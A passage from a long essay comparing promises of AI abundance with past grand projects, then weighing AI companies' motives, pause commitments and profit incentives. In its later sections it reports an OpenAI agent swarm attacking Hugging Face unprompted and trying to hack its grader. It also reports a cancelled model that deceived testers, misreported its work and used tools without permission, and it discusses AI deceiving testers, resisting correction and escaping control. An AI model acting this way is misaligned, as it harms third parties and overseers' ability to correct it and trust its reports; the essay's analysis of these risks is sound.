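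Strauss didn't mean that electricity would be free. A few days later he compared it to water, which many households paid for at a flat rate. Some of his defenders have since argued that he was thinking of nuclear fusion, then a secret research project, rather than the fission reactors companies later built. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. But Strauss said he was speaking for himself. A few months earlier, his own Commission had told Congress only that reactors might come to cost about as much as ordinary power stations.

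Electricity companies didn't believe him. The president of one in Cleveland called the idea "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for a fifth of the price, free fuel makes electricity only a fifth cheaper. The same arithmetic applies to the bottleneck in drug development. William Laurence, a science reporter at the New York Times, predicted that nuclear fuel would soon be extremely cheap, and it did become cheap. It now costs American reactors roughly half a cent per kilowatt-hour, but the reactors themselves are very expensive.

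The two newest reactors in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost around $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. If investors need a return of 8 per cent a year and the reactors run 90 per cent of the time, construction alone adds about 16 cents to each kilowatt-hour. That is almost as much as the average American household pays for a kilowatt-hour, including the cost of the power lines. In South Carolina, two companies abandoned a similar pair of reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and charged their customers for part of it.

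Reactors have been much better for people's health than for their electricity bills. Commonly used estimates put deaths from accidents and air pollution at about 2,500 per 100 terawatt-hours of electricity from coal, 300 from gas and 3 from nuclear power. The nuclear figure includes the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but not the hundreds of thousands of people who had to abandon their homes, or any help that civilian reactors gave to countries seeking nuclear weapons. Even so, where fear of reactors led a country to burn more coal, it probably killed many more people than it saved. This supports Amodei's view that misplaced fear can hold back a useful technology, and it is a good example of delay causing deaths.

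Strauss was in less of a hurry than his prediction suggests. In June 1956, some members of Congress wanted the government to pay for a large programme of atomic power stations. N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power* reports that Strauss said it would be foolish to build them just to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and insisted that "We are not engaged in a kilowatt race." He did take the rivalry seriously. A year earlier, N.Z. Press Association's *Peaceful Uses of Atom* reported his warning that the Soviet Union might take the lead within a generation, but he proposed training more engineers and scientists in response. His restraint wasn't only caution, since he also preferred to leave construction to private companies. Still, his example shows that someone can make an extravagant promise and worry about a foreign rival while opposing a crash programme.

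His other predictions have proved fairly accurate, though atomic power had very little to do with it. Famines are much rarer than they were in 1954, flying is far safer, and Americans live about nine years longer.

### Digging with nuclear bombs

The Commission had a stranger plan for cheap atomic energy, Project Plowshare, which would use nuclear explosions as industrial tools. NNSS's *Plowshare Program* (2023), a fact sheet from the Nevada test site, lists open-pit mines, dams and underground gas storage among the proposed uses. The US Energy Department's summary, also titled *Plowshare Program*, lists 27 tests with 35 explosions between December 1961 and May 1973.

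In July 1962, one of the earliest tests, Sedan, blew a hole about 100 metres deep and 390 metres wide in the Nevada desert. It showed that a bomb could move a great deal of earth quickly. It also dropped radioactive debris on several states, and HistoryNet reports that no other nuclear test in the United States produced more fallout. Aii's *Project Plowshare* puts the number of Americans exposed at 13 million. None of them had agreed to it, though for most the dose may have been tiny.

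In 1967 the Commission's laboratory at Livermore and a gas company set off a 29-kiloton bomb under New Mexico to release natural gas from the rock. According to LLNL's *The Plowshare Program*, the laboratory's own account, production rose to between six and eight times its earlier rate. The gas was radioactive, which the account describes as "some undesirabilities" in its quality.

The project ended after two more gas tests, the last in 1973, without having dug a harbour or canal. The test ban treaty of 1963 had given other governments a say in it. Physics Today's *Peaceful nuclear explosives* explains that the treaty made large excavations very difficult because it prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. A crater test in December 1968 then released radioactivity outside the test site, and *The Nuclear Testing Program* says that officials approved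 no further crater tests as a result.

Plowshare was a terrible idea, but its managers tested it in a desert before trying it on a coastline, and they could measure the fallout. They still set off explosions for more than eleven years before giving it up. Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024) attributes the project's appeal to 1950s optimism and the arms race. The laboratories that designed the bombs also had an obvious interest in finding peaceful uses for them.

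### Communism by 1980

In October 1961 the Soviet Communist Party adopted a programme that promised to build communism "in the main" within twenty years. *Building communism by numbers*, by Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger, describes how about a hundred economists, philosophers and statisticians helped draft the programme at a sanatorium outside Moscow. The drafters turned Marx's "higher phase" of communism into quantities. One plan behind the programme had the average citizen eating 85 kg of meat a year by 1975, up from 32 kg in 1958, and 106 kg of fruit by 1980, up from 10 kg. The party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, warned the drafters against promises that "we will not be able to keep", but then insisted on promising to overtake the United States in output per person by 1970.

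The table compares the targets in the CIA's *Economic Implications of Khrushchev's Speech on the Party Program* (1961) with the output recorded in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Soviet Industrial Output* (2000), which reproduces official Soviet statistics. The last column uses the lower end of each target.

| Product | 1960 | Target for 1980 | Output in 1980 | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
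| Oil (million tonnes) | 148 | 690–710 | 603 | 87% |
| Footwear (million pairs) | 419 | At least 900 | 743 | 83% |
| Coal (million tonnes) | 510 | 1,180–1,200 | 716 | 61% |
| Steel (million tonnes) | 65 | 250 | 148 | 59% |
| Cement (million tonnes) | 46 | 233–235 | 125 | 54% |
| Fabrics (billion square metres) | 6.6 | 20–22 | 10.7 | 54% |
| Electricity (billion kWh) | 292 | 2,700–3,000 | 1,294 | 48% |
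| Plastics (million tonnes) | 0.3 | 19–21 | 3.6 | 19% |

The Soviet Union quadrupled its oil and electricity output in twenty years. By 1980 it produced 603 million tonnes of oil to America's 425 million, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *USA/USSR* (1991), a yearbook that the two countries' statisticians compiled together. Farming did much worse. The Moscow correspondent Mark Frankland reported in *Communism's many broken promises embarrass Andropov* (1983) that the party had promised to raise farm output to three and a half times its 1960 level, but it rose by about half. The grain target for 1980 was about 300 million tonnes. In 1975 farmers brought in 137 million, and *Russians lower economic aims* adds that the harvest had fallen short of 200 million in four of the previous five years.

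Six days after Khrushchev presented the programme, CIA analysts wrote that its industrial goal "might well be reached" but that the country was very unlikely to meet the farming and consumer promises. They were right about food but too optimistic about industry. Other Western experts were at least as impressed. In the 1961 edition of his economics textbook, which students used throughout the West, Paul Samuelson predicted that Soviet national income would pass America's by 1984 (Artemov and Vodichev, 2024).

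The analysts also worked out that if the party met every target, Soviet industry would be two and a half to three times the size America's had been in 1960, yet the average Soviet consumer would live only slightly more than half as well as an American had that year. Most of the growth would go into factories that made equipment for other factories. The same could happen in an economy where robots build robots. If the owners kept using the new machines to make more machines, output could double every year for a decade while households noticed little difference.

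### Why the party kept the targets

Soviet leaders knew about the food problem almost at once. Time's *Communism* reported in 1962 that farms had produced less food in 1961 than in 1958, with 12 million more people to feed. Khrushchev told the party's Central Committee, "we just don't have enough". After his colleagues removed him in 1964, planners lowered several targets. Time's *Russia* reports that they cut the 1970 steel goal from 145 million tonnes to 124 million. Output that year was 116 million.

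The party could change a five-year plan fairly easily, but the 1961 programme had no procedure for revising its promises, and the party kept it for more than two decades. In June 1983 a new leader, Yuri Andropov, finally admitted to the Central Committee that parts of it had shown "elements of detachment from reality". Fokin and colleagues argue that the leaders published exact targets so that citizens could hold the party to them, but that lowering a target then meant admitting failure.

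Impossible targets also encourage people to lie. Time reported that Khrushchev blamed the poor harvest of 1960 on his subordinates, while the Central Committee resolved to expel members who invented figures. Officials could therefore expect a public scolding if they missed a target and expulsion if they were caught faking it. Many would fake the figures anyway, as Chinese officials had done two years earlier.

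For ordinary people, all this mainly meant queues and poor food. They had no vote on the plan and couldn't opt out of it. In June 1962 soldiers in Novocherkassk shot dead more than twenty people during protests over higher meat and butter prices. But no famine followed, partly because the government bought grain from the United States, as Pyvovarov recounts in *67 years ago Nikita Khrushchev decided to catch up*. Mao's government, by contrast, had exported grain during a much worse shortage. Carnevali (2023) credits Khrushchev's reforms with helping some of the country's most neglected people, even though the reforms fell short of his aims.

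### The Green Revolution

The plant breeders of the 1960s delivered more than Strauss or Khrushchev, though they had promised less. They wanted to grow enough food for poor countries with fast-growing populations. The Ford and Rockefeller Foundations and several governments' aid agencies paid for a rice institute in the Philippines, founded in 1960, and a wheat and maize centre in Mexico, founded in 1967. Their advantage came partly from scale. Around 1960, India's entire national rice programme made a few dozen crosses between varieties a year, while the new rice institute averaged more than 2,500 in its early years.

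*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) gives the best estimate of what the Green Revolution achieved. It covers 90 developing countries and uses the fact that breeders released improved varieties of different crops at different times. It first compares the yields of crops that had improved varieties with those of crops that didn't have them yet, then combines the results with what each country grew before the Green Revolution. Countries that grew mostly wheat and rice stood to gain a great deal early on, while those that relied on cassava gained less and later, for reasons unrelated to how well their governments ran the economy.

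"Two Blades of Grass: The Impact of the Green Revolution" found that new varieties raised yields of food crops by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. It also calculated that if the Green Revolution had started ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17 per cent lower in 2010, or $1,273 a year. The total loss up to then would have been about $83 trillion, roughly a year of world output, while the research cost a tiny fraction of that.

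The effect on income is harder to isolate than the effect on yields, because many of Asia's rice-growing countries were also industrialising. But even half the estimated gain would be enormous, and this is the best historical evidence for the claim that delaying a useful technology does great harm. A ten-year delay to study the social effects of the new rice would have left hundreds of millions of people poorer.

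The gains included longer lives. In an earlier version of the paper, Gollin and colleagues found that the new varieties reduced both deaths and births, and that delaying them by ten years would have left developing countries with 223 million more people in 2010. The extra food therefore didn't just feed a larger, equally hungry population. Farmers also needed less land, as the breeder Norman Borlaug had predicted. Others had feared that more profitable farming would lead people to clear more forest.

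The new wheat and rice did best with plenty of water and fertiliser, and growing them damaged the environment. In the Indian state of Punjab, farmers have pumped out groundwater much faster than rain replaces it. Fertiliser has polluted rivers, and pesticides have poisoned farm workers. The benefits were also uneven. Farmers with irrigated land gained first, while those on dry land could lose if the price of grain fell and their own harvests stayed the same. Much of Africa got little from the early varieties because breeders had started with crops that mattered more elsewhere. These problems are serious, though few people in Punjab would want to go back to the old yields. Governments could have prevented some of the harm by charging for water or by paying for research on sorghum sooner.

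Unlike most inventions, the new seed varieties had benefits that no company or government could easily keep to itself. The institutes gave the seed away, and a farmer who grew it could keep some of the harvest to plant or sell to a neighbour, so the technology spread to poor people without anyone having to redistribute anything. An AI company that rents out access to its best model has far more control over who benefits.

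### Comparing the cases with AI

| | Great Leap Forward | Soviet programme | American atomic power | Green Revolution | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could people report failures? | No, it could end a career | Up to a point | Yes, in most cases | Yes | Yes, but companies hold much of the evidence |
| Could anyone reverse it? | Yes, after millions had died | Yes, but slowly | Yes, at great expense | Yes, by changing seed | Today's systems, yes; a superintelligence, perhaps not |
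| Did anyone coerce people? | Yes, with violence | Yes | Rarely, but fallout reached people who had no say | Rarely | Rarely, but a launch could endanger everyone |
| Did rivals press for speed? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though Strauss resisted | A little | Yes, strongly |
| Was the benefit real? | The surplus was imaginary | Partly | Yes, but it wasn't cheap | Yes | Yes in research, unproven for the whole economy |

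People who think an AI project is going wrong are much freer to say so than Chinese officials were. Peng Dehuai lost his post for criticising the Leap, whereas Amodei left OpenAI over its approach to safety and started a competitor. But outsiders still depend on the companies for much of what they know, and the White House accord of September 2026 leaves the companies largely to police themselves. A misaligned system might also deceive its testers, much as county officials deceived Mao's inspectors. None of the older projects had this risk, because a technology such as a nuclear reactor can't try to hide its own faults.

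A company can withdraw a chatbot in an afternoon, but abandoning AI development altogether would be harder because investors have paid for data centres that will be worth little unless AI use keeps growing. Nuclear power had the same problem on a smaller scale. In South Carolina, for example, customers were charged for two reactors that were never finished. Financial losses can only make people reluctant to stop, whereas a superintelligence that resisted correction could make stopping impossible.

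AI companies can't force anyone to use their products, and most of the harm they have done so far, such as using books without permission, is the kind courts can deal with. A dangerous AI launch is most like the fallout from Sedan. The Commission put the people living downwind at risk without asking them, and they couldn't avoid that risk by refusing to buy a product, though this wasn't coercion in any ordinary sense.

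Every case involved rivalry. Gollin and colleagues point out that the Green Revolution got some of its funding because of the Cold War, when American officials feared that hungry peasants would turn to communism. That competition did little damage, since both sides could gain from better rice and neither had to skip safety checks to grow it. By contrast, AI developers are competing over a technology that some of them think could kill everyone, and a rival may catch up while they do safety work.

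The evidence for AI's promise is much stronger than the evidence for the Great Leap Forward's. The surplus that Chinese leaders expected existed only on paper, whereas proof-checking software has confirmed some of AI's mathematical results step by step. But those results don't show that AI will make services such as hip operations cheap, and American productivity growth was still ordinary in late 2026. Anyone who cut pensions or closed a medical school now because they expected abundance from AI would be repeating Mao's mistake of relying on a surplus that didn't yet exist.

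Overall, AI today looks most like atomic power in the 1950s. The technology works, open societies are developing it, and governments see it as a contest. Nobody knows what it will cost to supply the promised benefits to everyone. If the similarity held, AI would most likely become a useful industry that falls short of what its advocates predicted.

### How to choose cases fairly

That conclusion depends on the four cases in the table, which were not chosen at random. Critics of grand projects like to write about the Great Leap Forward, while enthusiasts prefer the Green Revolution. Suppose that out of 100 projects that promised abundance, 5 ended in disaster, 10 delivered it and 85 produced modest results or quietly closed. A critic could write accurately about only the 5 and an enthusiast about only the 10, and readers of either would badly misjudge the next project's prospects.

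A fairer method is to write a rule for choosing cases before looking at how they turned out. The rule might include every project since 1900 whose leaders promised to make some important good nearly free within a generation, and used that promise to ask for public money or sacrifices. The list would include dull disappointments, such as America's synthetic fuel programme of the 1980s and Japan's "fifth generation" computers, as well as successes that people now take for granted, such as bringing electricity to farms. The disappointments would probably be the most numerous cases. They would also be the hardest to find, because historians have written far less about them.

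To learn whether grand promises do harm, a researcher would also need to study projects that went ahead without them. Shipping containers, for example, made it very cheap to move goods around the world, and hardly anyone said they would lead to utopia. If such projects did just as well with less money and fewer accidents, that would suggest that grand promises do more harm than good.

Researchers would also have to be consistent about whose promises they judged. Atomic power fell far short of what Strauss promised, but only moderately short of what his Commission told Congress. AI could fall short of Musk's promises and still exceed what most economists forecast. Cases also shouldn't count as independent if one influenced another. Khrushchev had promised to overtake America in meat and milk a few months before Mao promised to overtake Britain, so their failures are only partly independent.

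Even a perfect sample couldn't include a project that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile it. The absence of such disasters from history is therefore weak evidence that they are unlikely. It would be fairly weak evidence even without this problem. If 100 projects had each carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all.

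### Where the comparison breaks down

Some of the differences favour AI. The worst features of the Great Leap required a state, because no company can confiscate a family's grain, stop people from leaving their village or close the markets that would have shown a shortage. Critics who compare AI companies directly with Mao's government leave out most of what made it so deadly. AI companies also compete with one another, so each has a reason to point out the others' failures. These protections matter a great deal, but they would weaken if a government took over the leading company or if officials came to rely on AI to police the public.

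The main difference that makes AI riskier is that humanity survived all the earlier failures and could change course. China imported grain in 1961, though far too late for millions of people, the Commission stopped blasting craters, and Soviet planners eventually lowered their targets. If a superintelligence took control or killed everyone at launch, people could not correct the mistake. A failed launch could therefore be worse than the Great Leap, even if the people responsible were far more humane and had never coerced anyone.

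The speed at which a technology spreads matters for the same reason. A reactor takes years to build and a new rice variety takes a season to grow, so people usually had time to notice a fault before it was everywhere. A developer can copy software to a million computers in a day. The Green Revolution could safely go fast because a farmer who planted a bad variety lost one harvest, and other farmers could see the result before they planted it. AI for reading scans or designing proteins is fairly similar, and the history of the new rice is a good argument for getting it to patients quickly. But a system that nobody could switch off can't be tried first on a small scale where a failure would do limited damage.

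## Whether the vision changes what AI developers do

Mao's government planted less grain because it believed it had a surplus, so the vision of abundance clearly changed what people did. Its effect on AI developers is harder to judge because they also have investors to satisfy and competitors to beat. They might build AI just as quickly without the promise of abundance.

People who blame or praise the vision usually mean that it makes developers work harder, accept more risk or discount harm that is already happening. These effects can occur separately. An engineer who dreams of curing cancer might work every weekend and still refuse to release a dangerous model. For each claim, the table gives evidence that would support it and another explanation that researchers would have to rule out.

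| The vision makes developers... | Evidence that would support this | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Work harder | Believers work longer hours than doubters, or turn down better pay elsewhere | They own shares that may make them rich |
| Accept more risk | Believers approve a launch that equally informed doubters would refuse | They fear that a rival will launch first |
| Discount present harms | Believers do less about a known harm after someone reminds them of the promised benefits | The harm costs the company nothing |

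The best test would be an experiment inside a company in which only some teams heard a talk about abundance just before deciding whether to release a model. Companies have little reason to run one, so most of the evidence comes from psychology studies of volunteers and from the companies' past actions.

### Does imagining a utopia make people act?

In 2018 the psychologist Julian Fernando and colleagues found that people who had just thought about an ideal society were more critical of their own and more willing to help change it. The team suggested that the motivation came from comparing the two societies.

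Later experiments were less encouraging. *What could be?* (Lizzio‐Wilson, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) reused data from four online experiments with 1,078 North Americans. Each had randomly assigned people to think about either the future or the present of a political issue, such as economic inequality, climate change or gun laws. Imagining a future in which the problem was gone had few significant effects on people's attitudes or willingness to act. One experiment also varied whether people compared the future with the present, but this made little difference.

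The experiments could still have missed a weak effect. The smallest had 196 participants in two groups, which gave it about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. A difference of that size would put roughly 66 per cent of the utopian group above the other group's average. The experiment would often have missed a much smaller difference.

Lizzio‐Wilson and colleagues then looked more closely at the 509 people who had imagined a better future. One subgroup, who described fairer futures that seemed possible to them, were less satisfied with the present system than the others and more willing to act. But the researchers hadn't assigned people to that subgroup, so it is unclear what caused what. People who already intend to campaign for something may find it easier to imagine winning.

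The content of a utopia also seems to affect how much it motivates people. In *Imagining Our Future*, Fernando compared people who wrote about a green utopia with people who wrote about a science-fiction one. Writing about the green utopia made people more eager to change their society, partly because they felt more able to make a difference. Writing about the science-fiction utopia, which offered more leisure and material comfort, had no such effect.

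Altman and Musk promise something much closer to the science-fiction version, but that doesn't necessarily mean their vision motivates hardly anyone. An ordinary volunteer can recycle but can't build a superintelligence, whereas an engineer at OpenAI can at least help build one. If people are motivated by feeling able to make a difference, the promise of AI abundance could affect the people building AI far more than the public.

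Pleasant fantasies can also make people less energetic. Heather Kappes and Gabriele Oettingen reported four experiments in 2011 in which volunteers who imagined a desired future going perfectly had less energy afterwards than those who imagined something less positive. In one, students who fantasised about an ideal week felt less energetic and got less done. But these were brief daydreams about personal success, and AI researchers also have colleagues, deadlines and salaries to keep them working.

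### Does it make people careless?

There is better evidence that a promise of large benefits can change how people judge risk. In a study published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. People who learned that a technology had large benefits tended to judge it less dangerous, even though they had learned nothing new about its dangers. They seemed to judge both the benefits and the risks from a general feeling about the technology. A developer who thinks mostly about cures could lower their estimate of the launch risk in the same way. A focus on extinction could just as easily lead someone to underestimate the benefits.

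Lizzio‐Wilson and colleagues describe another study in which imagining an ideal future made people more hopeful about the climate but also less afraid. The two changes had opposite effects on their willingness to act. Losing some fear may not matter much for a climate campaigner who still has hope, but it matters more for someone deciding whether to launch a superintelligence, because fear is one of the main reasons to delay.

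People also interpret evidence in ways that suit them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues asked pairs of students to read the same evidence about a road accident and negotiate a settlement to the lawsuit. Of the pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28 per cent failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned afterwards. Knowing their side had apparently changed how fair they thought each offer was. The experiment involved no utopian vision, so it supports the idea that money can distort developers' judgement at least as well as it supports the idea that visions can.

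None of these studies shows that a promised future makes people ignore present harm. Fernando's 2018 result is slight evidence of the opposite, since thinking about utopia made people more critical of the society they lived in. But people who are very critical of society can still readily excuse what their own company does.

### From volunteers to companies

The volunteers in most of these studies spent a few minutes on an exercise and then answered questions about what they felt or intended. AI developers work on the technology for years, make real decisions and stand to earn a lot of money. A small effect in a laboratory could grow if colleagues repeated the same hopes to one another every day, or disappear if a safety team had to approve their decisions.

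A company can also become more confident in its vision without persuading anyone, because it chooses whom to hire and doubters can leave. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. If a company has 100 employees, 20 of whom doubt that its plans are safe, and half the doubters leave, doubters make up only about 11 per cent of the remaining staff.

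### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will keep increasingly capable models safe. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that critics accuse the company of weakening the policy by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic made the familiar argument that if it stopped, less careful rivals would carry on. It added that a developer that stopped alone would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

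This explanation reveals little about motive, since sincere believers and cynics could both give it. The change shows that Anthropic no longer wanted to commit to stopping if its competitors didn't. It also makes the company's other voluntary promises less reassuring, because the company could revise those too.

In September, Amodei published his essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons included the growing use of AI to build better AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. They also tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

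This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim that the vision blinds people to risk. Amodei repeated his hopes for AI at the start of the same essay, but new evidence of danger had changed his mind about the pace of development. However, he wanted developers to gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so his company would have given up much less under his plan than by pausing alone.

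### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI made a more costly decision that month. On 28 September, it confirmed that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help. Zeff (2026) described this in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a new model over safety.

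The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that, in alignment tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

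The decision is evidence against the claim that AI developers always put promised benefits first. A more capable model might have helped scientists sooner, and it would have increased OpenAI's sales. The company gave up at least some of both benefits because of its own test results.

The cancellation is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts safety before profit, because the model would also have been a poor product. Few businesses want an agent that uses their accounts without permission and then misreports what it did. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by cancelling the release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers already had something new.

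OpenAI also kept developing more capable systems. Zeff reported that the company would work on making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable. By November it was publishing protein designs from GPT-6.2. The delay was therefore short, and it applied to releasing a model rather than building one. That matters for launch risk because a superintelligence could escape from the company's own computers before any customer used it.

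A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that mainly endangered other people. If a company refused to sell such a model, or stopped training it, that would be much better evidence of its priorities.

### "In the name of the greater good"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They reject what they call its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

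The signatories are an unusual coalition. They include Steven Pinker and Émile Torres, who both worry about utopian reasoning, and the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. Another is Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

The statement contains two different accusations about motive. Its signatories write that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, which suggests that the company knows it is less safe than it appears. But Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which suggests that its leaders believe what they say. Each could be true of different people at the company, or of the same person at different times. The difference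 matters because an outside inspection could embarrass someone who was pretending, while a sincere believer might dismiss a bad result as acceptable for the sake of an important mission.

The number of signatures doesn't show which accusation is right, since few signatories can know what Anthropic's leaders privately think. Some also have interests of their own, including Igor Babuschkin, who runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf, who helped found Hugging Face. The statement's factual claims are easier to check than its claims about motive. Anthropic did drop its commitments to pause unilaterally, and it is developing AI that helps build better AI, as Amodei acknowledged in September.

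### Would profit be enough?

Money alone can give an AI company a strong reason to hurry. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in a share sale at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Hiscott and Hendrycks reported. If a pause delayed all the company's future profits by a year, and investors expected a return of 10 per cent a year, the shares would lose about 9 per cent of their value, or $136 billion, even if no rival took advantage.

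Shareholders who care only about their shares should accept the pause only if it lowers the chance of a ruinous catastrophe by about 10 percentage points. Each percentage point is worth roughly $15 billion to them. Jones estimates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, which comes to about $34 trillion for the United States alone, more than 2,000 times the shareholders' figure. A company that followed its shareholders' financial interest would therefore take risks that were terrible for everyone else, whether or not anyone at the company believed in utopia.

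This arithmetic slightly overstates the pressure not to pause, because shareholders and executives would presumably want to avoid dying in the same catastrophe. But it also leaves out competition, which adds to the pressure. Customers who switch to a rival during a pause may never come back, so a company could lose much more than one year's growth.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this argument. They think the main danger comes from building AI in an economy that aims at endless growth, because its incentives ("competition, profit, speed") conflict with safety. Greater efficiency may not help. When a factory learns to use less energy per product, its owners usually make more products instead of saving the energy, and AI companies could do the same with cheaper computing.

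They propose an economy that aims for enough rather than as much as possible. They would cap the use of natural resources, treat AI as common property and favour human-controlled tools over autonomous agents. A company with those aims would have much less reason to race, since a surgical robot slightly better than an existing one wouldn't need to take over the whole market.

The argument is convincing about incentives but less so about how they would become the AI's own goals. O'Neill and colleagues write that developing AI in such an economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. That doesn't follow, because a company's goals need not become its product's goals. A company that wants higher profits could train a model to be modest and obedient if customers preferred that.

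Governments can also rush without pressure from growth-seeking companies. Mao and Khrushchev had no shareholders to satisfy, but both set reckless targets, partly to overtake richer countries. Profit is enough to explain the rush in Silicon Valley, but if every AI company became a public body, governments that feared one another could still hurry.

### What the vision adds

Profit is a much weaker explanation for why these companies exist. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, when there was little reason to expect a general AI system to earn money soon. Amodei says he has worked on AI for twelve years because he believed it could greatly improve human life. Someone who mainly wanted to get rich in 2014 had safer options. The vision seems to have helped start the race, even if money now has more influence on its speed.

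In a Time article, *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, the religion scholar Bucar (2026) argues that technology leaders' "eschatology", or beliefs about how history ends, is shaping how they develop AI. Such beliefs could plausibly affect what a company builds as well as how fast. A company that wanted only steady profits might sell many narrow tools, such as ones for reading scans or planning deliveries. Someone who expects superintelligence to settle humanity's future has a reason to aim for that instead and to consider coming second almost worthless.

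But a winner-takes-all market would create the same fear of coming second. A machine that could do every job would also be worth more than any narrow tool, so investors with no interest in utopia could still choose to pursue such a machine. To show that the utopian vision made the difference, someone would need to find developers who faced similar incentives but held different beliefs and made different decisions.

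The same vision can also support opposite policies. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called human empowerment "the reason to keep building AI" and also the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The vision alone therefore can't determine a company's pace. It may influence how leaders explain their decisions more than the decisions themselves.

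### Separating the explanations

Companies' reactions to new laws could reveal more about their motives than their essays do. The table shows how a company with only one motive should respond to a slowdown that binds every developer, including foreign ones, and to a heavy tax on AI profits that doesn't change the pace of development.

| Main reason for haste | Slowdown for everyone | Heavy tax on profits |
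|---|---|---|
| Fear of rivals | Accept | Accept, if rivals pay it too |
| Profit | Resist, unless it protects a lead | Resist |
| Belief in abundance | Resist, unless the danger seems greater than the benefits | Accept |

Real companies have mixed motives, and a tax could slow development by leaving less money to invest. But a company that blames its rivals for its speed should welcome a common limit. OpenAI has moved in this direction with *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which supports "pacing the frontier" through joint action by developers and government measures that change incentives. Amodei has called for both a common slowdown and progressive taxes. So far, these public positions fit fear of rivals better than a simple desire for profit.

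Lobbying is a better test than public statements because companies ask for specific rules when they lobby. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken AI safety bills. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. Some ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were so new that staff were still working out whether they could turn them into law.

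That is a reasonable excuse for a draft written within weeks of the essay. But *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls such weak starting terms a very bad sign, since lawmakers usually bargain down from what a company first requests. If Anthropic's later drafts include a binding limit on the pace of development, and the company spends money to get it passed, that will be strong evidence that fear of rivals kept it from slowing down.
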